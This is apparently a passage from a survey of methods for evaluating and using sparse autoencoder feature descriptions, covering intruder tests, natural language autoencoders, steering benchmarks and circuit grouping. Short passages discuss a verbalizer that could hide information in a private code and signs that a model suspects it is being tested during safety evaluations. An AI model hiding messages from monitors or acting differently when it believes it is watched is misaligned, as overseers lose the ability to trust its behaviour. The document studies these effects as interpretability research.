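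When a judge can't match a description to its feature, the description may be poor, or the feature may follow no pattern that people can recognise. Paulo and Belrose (2026) offer a way to separate these cases in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A person or language model sees five texts of 32 tokens each and has to find the intruder. Four of the texts activate the feature, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Markers surround the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

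The researchers took the test themselves for 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for texts with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which were mostly higher. So for most of these features, examples alone were enough to recognise a pattern.

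Paulo and Belrose also developed a version that needs less computation because it uses an embedding model instead of a large language model. It measures whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. Existing embedding models did this poorly, so the researchers had to train one for the task.

If evaluators can find the intruders for a feature but can't match its description, the description is probably at fault. If they can do neither, a better explainer may not help. When two features share a description, though, the usual intruder is too easy. An intruder for F1 might be a sentence about football with a marker on "the", which anyone could spot without noticing that the other four texts are mathematical. A stricter version would use four texts from F1 and one from F2, a recipe, with the plural nouns marked in all five. If people can pick out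 the recipe, the features differ in a readable way that the shared description omits.

Several other tests also examine features without their descriptions, but they start from a list of known concepts. Gulko, Peng and Kumar's *CE-Bench* (2025) uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. To choose the subjects, the researchers took over 117 million entries from the public database Wikidata and filtered out obscure, abstract and ambiguous ones. They then drew 1,000 at random from the remaining 16,000 or so and checked them by hand. The pairs provide controlled contrasts in what a story says about a familiar subject, and were not designed for grammatical contrasts such as singular versus plural.

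*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) measures how differently a feature responds to texts about different concepts, such as the topics in a collection of news articles. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap. A feature that is active for only one concept scores 1. On all five datasets, SAE features for Google's Gemma separated the concepts better than the model's own neurons did, and larger dictionaries did better than smaller ones.

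Features with high separability scores can still be hard to tell apart. Suppose the concepts are mathematics, cooking and sport. A feature for integrals, a feature for the word "theorem" and F1 would all get perfect scores because each is active only on mathematics. Larger dictionaries could score better on this measure and still contain more features that share a description.

Härle and colleagues' Feature Monosemanticity Score starts from a classifier that recognises a concept from SAE features. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), the score measures how the classifier's performance changes when researchers remove or add features. This could hint at redundancy, because removing one of two duplicate features should make little difference. Like the separability score, this score needs texts with concept labels.

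*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes Mercorio and colleagues' SFAL as a test of semantic and functional neighbourhoods, and SFAL's full name refers to the alignment between them. The idea is that features with similar descriptions should also behave similarly. The test can therefore show when two features share a description but behave differently. It is less suited to finding shared descriptions among features that behave almost alike, because it counts similar descriptions for such features as a success.

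### Rebuilding a model's activity from text

All of these tests use a limited set of texts, features or concepts. A more demanding test is to rebuild the model's internal activity from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that does this. The method describes the entire list of numbers in one layer at one token, not a single feature, so its results don't transfer directly to feature labels, but they show what this kind of test can achieve.

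The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers in place of a word's vector and writes several short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and outputs a new list. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the original, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ the average over many tokens, the result is the fraction of variance explained:

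$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, while training the reconstructor to use those texts better. This raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

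Reconstruction penalises shared descriptions automatically. If two states $\mathbf{h}_1$ and $\mathbf{h}_2$ have the same text, the reconstructor has to output the same list for both. The best it can do is the midpoint between them, so the average squared error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2 \rVert^2$$

The penalty is large for very different states and small for similar ones. Let $V$ be the total variance, the denominator in the formula above. At an FVE of 0.7, the level the researchers reached, the average error is $0.3V$, so two states with that error could share a text even if the squared distance between them were as large as $1.2V$. The average squared distance between two randomly drawn states is $2V$. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't guarantee that every text identifies one state, or even a small group of very similar ones.

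### Whether the text also has to be true

The verbalizer could get a high score by using a private code, much like a serial number, that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this by initially training on summaries and penalizing the verbalizer for moving too far from the resulting writing style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

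A text with an ordinary meaning can score well on reconstruction and still describe a state wrongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score measures only whether a text contains enough information to find the right state. They imagine an explanation in two parts. The first lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the state represents a decision to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to locate the state, deleting the second part leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

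This is a hypothetical extreme case, and Šekrst and Geld accept that claims about a state's role can affect the reconstruction. They argue that the score doesn't depend on whether such a claim is true. The argument holds for the reconstruction score by itself, and Anthropic's results give it some support. The verbalizer often invents details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such false claims stayed about as common throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

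Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims about the input text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false but related claims and then unrelated false claims, though these trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the context, and not to truth as such. But a false claim about a Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history, which is true. Closeness and partial truth predict the same order, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It also didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

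The Anthropic researchers don't treat reconstruction as sufficient either. They recommend looking for themes that recur at several tokens, because recurring claims about the input were more often true. They also recommend confirming any important finding by another method. In one case, the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, the texts suggested that an early version of the model was treating English-speaking users as native speakers of other languages. The researchers later found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies.

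Some claims are much harder to confirm, such as the claim that a model suspects it is being tested. The verbalizer's texts sometimes indicate this suspicion even when the model's written output doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more of these signs in safety tests than in ordinary use, and fewer after they made the test prompts more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from this suspicion also had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers would need a prompt for which the descriptions predict different results, such as one that looks artificial but gives the model good reason to believe it comes from a real user.

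## What a description is evidence for

A test result can favour one account of a feature over another only if the two accounts give it different probabilities. The same is true of a description. An explainer wrote it after reading some excerpts, and it is evidence to the extent that the explainer would have written something else about a different feature. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are the possible accounts of a feature and $D$ is its description, then

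$$P(A_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid A_i)\,P(A_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid A_j)\,P(A_j)}$$

### Four accounts of a "plural nouns" feature

Suppose the description is "plural nouns", and a reader starts with four accounts of the feature that seem equally likely. The table's second column gives an invented probability that the explainer would write "plural nouns" under each account. The probability is slightly lower for recipes because the explainer might mention the conspicuous food words.

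| What the feature is active on | Chance of "plural nouns" | After the description | After also testing a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns in any text | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Plural nouns in mathematical prose | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Plural nouns in recipes | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Names of months | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The description nearly rules out the months account, lowering its probability from 0.25 to 0.02, but leaves the other three almost equally likely. The reader's uncertainty about which account is right falls only from 2 bits to about 1.7.

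The last column adds the observation that the feature is inactive on "slice the onions thinly". In the calculation, this has a probability of 0.95 if the feature is active only in mathematical prose or only on months, and 0.05 otherwise. The observation raises the probability of the mathematical account from 0.34 to 0.87. It also makes the months account a little more likely again, and the reader would need a different text, such as a proof containing plural nouns, to rule out the months account.

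The same words can be stronger evidence if they come from a different explainer. Suppose the explainer had also seen texts on which the feature was inactive, and would therefore write just "plural nouns" for either of the narrow features only 20% of the time. The probability that the feature is active on plural nouns in any text would then rise to 0.9 / 1.35, or 0.67. A reader who doesn't know what the explainer saw can't tell which calculation applies.

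What a description is evidence for also depends on how common each kind of feature is. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts, so a large dictionary might contain one feature for plural nouns in general and twenty for plural nouns in particular kinds of text. If the explainer is equally likely to write "plural nouns" for each of the 21, a reader who takes the description to cover every plural noun will be right less than 5% of the time.

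### From what activates a feature to what it does

Most descriptions are based on excerpts that activate a feature, so they are only indirect evidence of its effects. Suppose a feature might either make the model more likely to write "are" or have no effect on the output. If it would activate on the same texts in both cases, the explainer would receive the same excerpts, so its description can't show which is true. A reader can only guess the effect from how features that activate on similar texts usually behave.

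An early study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), found this guess unreliable for neurons. The researchers examined 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 neurons, drawn from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description.

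On average, neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. A neuron for "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence, and a neuron for colour words was inactive on "magenta". The explainers and the units have since changed, so these error rates are mainly of historical interest.

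The second half of the study tested how neurons affect the model's output. Suppose a model reads "The year after 2023 is" while some of its neurons take the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made swaps of this kind in tasks about unit conversion, numerical comparison, verb tense and capital cities. Neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except when the descriptions were about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained neurons with the right effect, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

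Huang and colleagues also point out that neurons with different functions could share a description. "Numerical values" might fit both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that compares two numbers.

### Describing and scoring effects

Paulo and colleagues propose a score for descriptions of effects. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up, which researchers call steering. If $z$ is the description, the intervention score is

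$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the judge assigns to the description after reading the text. The score is high if the judge finds the description much more likely after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text. Steering has to be equally strong for every feature in a comparison, because strong enough steering can make the model repeat the same few words, and that is easy to describe whatever the feature is. The researchers measure strength by how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions.

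In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The feature for words about reputation fits this pattern. Its effect is easier to describe than its inputs, and its ordinary description had a detection score of only 0.6.

McCann considers intervention scoring closer than detection to a test of identity, but notes that the same description may correctly predict the effects of several features. In the hand-labelled set, 25 features have the label "promotes singular verbs". If all 25 labels are accurate, turning up any one of those features should produce more singular verbs, so every label could score well.

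In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had an explainer describe features from their effects on the model's output. One method multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's last layer into token scores, then gives the explainer the 50 tokens the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. Another turns the feature up on 32 short passages and records which tokens' scores change most. Both need far less computation than searching millions of tokens for excerpts that activate the feature.

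To test a description against the feature's effects, a judge reads three sets of text, one generated while steering the feature and two while steering randomly chosen features, and picks the set that fits the description. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. Descriptions of effects usually did better than ordinary descriptions on this test, but worse at predicting what activates the feature. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

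This test has the same weakness as detection with random texts, because a random feature is usually about something unrelated. A more useful version would replace the two random features with others that have the same description.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar, and in another 23% the effect was a broader version of the input concept. Assuming that a feature promotes whatever activates it would therefore be right, or right but too narrow, in about two-thirds of cases. In another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and the remaining 13% had no clear relation. One feature is active in texts about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, its two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade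 war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Output descriptions can therefore separate features that share an input description. But different features can also share an output description, as do the 25 features that promote singular verbs.

### Choosing a feature to steer with

People often find a feature to steer with by searching for its description. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *AxBench*. They took 500 descriptions for each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 models and amplified the corresponding features while the model followed everyday instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the described concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. SAE features scored much worse than a prompt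 that asked for the concept.

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. The description may be wrong, or the feature may detect a concept without having much influence on whether the model writes about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for the second problem. They listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most, then turned the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The output score measures how much more likely the best-ranked of these tokens becomes:

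$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. A separate input score measures how often the tokens that activate the feature are among the same 20.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering moderately with it had no clear effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering with it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

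The researchers then repeated part of the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out features with low output scores. The table compares the new results with the original ones. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeat run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
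| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from comparing their filtered features with the original run. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement is about 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. The filter also removes the rejected features' concepts, so the two averages cover different concepts. Even so, the results show that the benchmark's descriptions often lead to features that are poor for steering.

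Better labels may help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They scored each feature as a detector for a tag such as "baseball", penalising both missed posts and false alarms. They also required a minimum output score, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and chose a steering strength for each pair. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. Because they changed the labels, the selection and the steering strengths together, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the labels.

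These benchmarks don't compare features that share a description. The most direct evidence comes from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, where three Llama features described as "references to coffee" changed the output in different ways. But those features are in three different layers, which may account for some of the difference.

Some related features also appear to be about equally good for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares each feature's direction with the one a simple classifier uses to detect the target behaviour. Features with directions close to the classifier's tended to steer about equally well, although those with the strongest statistical link to the behaviour were not always the best. Features that steer equally well can still change the text in different ways.

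### "The model uses a 'plural nouns' feature"

Circuit studies often lead to claims such as "the model uses a 'plural nouns' feature to choose the verb". McCann suggests reading this as "the model uses one of the features described as 'plural nouns'", of which there are 101 in the hand-labelled set. The experimenters know which feature they changed and can remove the ambiguity by giving its site and index number. The problem arises when readers rely on the label alone, for example by searching another dictionary for "plural nouns" and expecting the feature they find to have the same function.

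A claim that the network "uses" a feature also needs evidence. Researchers often switch a feature off and see whether the output changes, but this test can miss a feature the network uses if other features carry the same information. Suppose a later layer favours "are" over "is" whenever the total signal for a plural subject is at least 1. F3 is active on plural nouns in any text and supplies 1.2, while F1 is active on them only in mathematical prose and supplies 1.1. When both are active, switching off either one leaves the total above 1, so the layer still favours "are".

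| Text | Total signal | Without F1 | Without F3 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the roots of both polynomials" | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| "the ministers" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the mathematical text, the model still favours "are" if either feature is missing, and changes its answer only if both are missing. Someone who switched them off one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Marks and colleagues selected features by their indirect effects, which are also measured by changing one feature at a time, so their method could miss both. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that such redundancy can make a feature seem unnecessary even though the model uses it, but gives no estimate of how often this happens.

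The method of switching a feature off matters as well. Replacing the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction also removes the error term, and the loss of that information could change the output by itself. The survey recommends leaving everything else in place and subtracting only the feature's own contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The error term may still contain information about plurals, so even this edit doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

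An edit can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that works roughly like this. Suppose a layer has two components. The first is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the verb but is normally always 0. A singular sentence then has the activity (0, 0) and a plural one (1, 0). A researcher tests the direction halfway between the two components by giving the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along it. The result is (½, ½). The second component is no longer 0, so the verb changes. The researcher can therefore control the verb without learning how the model normally chooses it.

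### Labels such as "reasoning"

A description that names an abstract activity is especially weak evidence that the feature tracks that activity, because the activity usually comes with recognisable words. A feature that is active on "wait" or "let's break this down" and a feature that tracks the reasoning itself will both have excerpts full of reasoning, so the explainer could easily describe both as "step-by-step reasoning".

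Ma, Liang and colleagues support their concern about such cues with a mathematical model, in which the activity on a reasoning text is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a cue that is always present. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. With a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code reduces the size of each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

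With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k - 1 = 100$, the cue has size 1 and shrinks to 0.75. Each of the other hundred coordinates has a typical size of only 0.1, and on average just over one in a hundred exceeds the cut-off of 0.25. Together they keep about 0.2% of the squared size of the varying part. The model assumes that each of these directions already has its own feature, so it doesn't show what a real SAE will learn, but it is a reason to start with a higher probability for the cue.

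The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, the researchers chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then added to ordinary text a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly. This made 45–90% of the features significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 main combinations, the effect was large for 23–66% of features.

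For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern each might detect and tried to find counterexamples in up to ten rounds. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts to try to keep it inactive. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

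The criteria are strict, and a persistent search might find exceptions to many ordinary labels too. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the models lack internal reasoning. Such reasoning could be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in the same feature. Their results are best read as evidence against trusting a "reasoning" label that rests only on a difference in activity between two kinds of text.

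A small steering test adds little evidence. The abstract reports minimal changes, but steering one of the three features reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Even that drop doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning, because strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways.

### Grouping features on purpose

Shared names can also help simplify a circuit, which may contain hundreds of features. Researchers at Anthropic therefore grouped features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". In one such circuit, a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The differences between the model's Texas features may not matter to someone who wants to know whether it represents Texas as an intermediate step.

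Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, automate the grouping without using descriptions. They represent each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how strongly. Each token has a position in a shared space, given by the model's activity in all layers at that token. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the lowest total cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

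$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from token $p$ to token $q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight between their positions. Features that are active in similar contexts are close together even if they are in different layers.

In a test of the groups, a language model wrote a caption from half of a group's members and then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture that included features from other groups. The captions were useful but far from reliable, with scores between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the model and the size of the circuit, compared with 0.50 for the weakest alternative.

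The method measures only where features are active, so it could group a feature that detects plural subjects with one that is active on the same words but promotes plural verbs. Cao and colleagues also replaced features in one layer with their supposed counterparts in another and measured how well the model still predicted text. For neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B, the loss was about 2.748 with both their own method and a rival method, although a language model judged 59% of their pairs similar and only 17% of the rival's. This test can therefore hardly distinguish good matches from bad ones. A better test would use a task in which the features make a clear difference.

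The researchers also recommend leaving a feature ungrouped, or marking it as uncertain, when small errors in its distances could change which group is closest. Suppose a feature's average distance is 3 from the centre of one group and 5 from the centre of the next nearest. An error of less than 1 in each distance can't change which group is closer. If the distances were 3 and 3.2, an error of just over 0.1 in each could do so.

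Grouping is justified when the differences between the members don't matter for the question at hand. For a group of "plural nouns" features in a circuit for verb agreement, researchers would need to check that each member pushes the verb in the same direction on the sentences in the task. They should also switch off the whole group and compare the result with switching off an equally large and active group of other features. This would reveal effects that redundancy hides when they switch off one feature at a time. The conclusion then applies to the group and to that task. F1 and F3 might be interchangeable in sentences from algebra textbooks, but not in news reports, where F1 is inactive. Listing the members' index numbers lets someone with a different question divide the group again.

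### Which test each claim needs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades the evidence for four kinds of claim. It treats a label based only on selected activating excerpts as weak evidence, and many automated descriptions start from only such excerpts. The table applies the survey's grades to examples about F1.

| Claim | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
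| F1 is active on plural nouns in mathematical prose. | The description predicts F1's activity on new texts. | It also passes tests with hard negatives and counterexamples, and separates F1 from similar features. |
| F1's activity can be used to detect mathematical texts. | It works on new data and compares well with a relevant baseline. | It works on other kinds of data, its probabilities are accurate, and rival methods had the same information. |
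| The model uses F1 to choose plural verbs. | Changing F1 has the predicted effect on the verb. | The effect follows changes in meaning, reconstruction error doesn't explain it, and researchers have tested other routes. |
| Turning up F1 makes the model write more mathematics. | It works better than a baseline, and researchers have checked the effect on other abilities. | It holds up against equally well-tuned alternatives, and researchers have measured its side effects and how long it lasts. |

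Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the others. If a judge can match F1's description to the right texts among those of eight similar features, that supports the first claim but not the third, because the test doesn't involve the model's output. F1 could detect mathematical texts very well without affecting what the model writes. Steering could also succeed, as the fourth claim requires, even if the model never normally uses F1 to produce mathematics.
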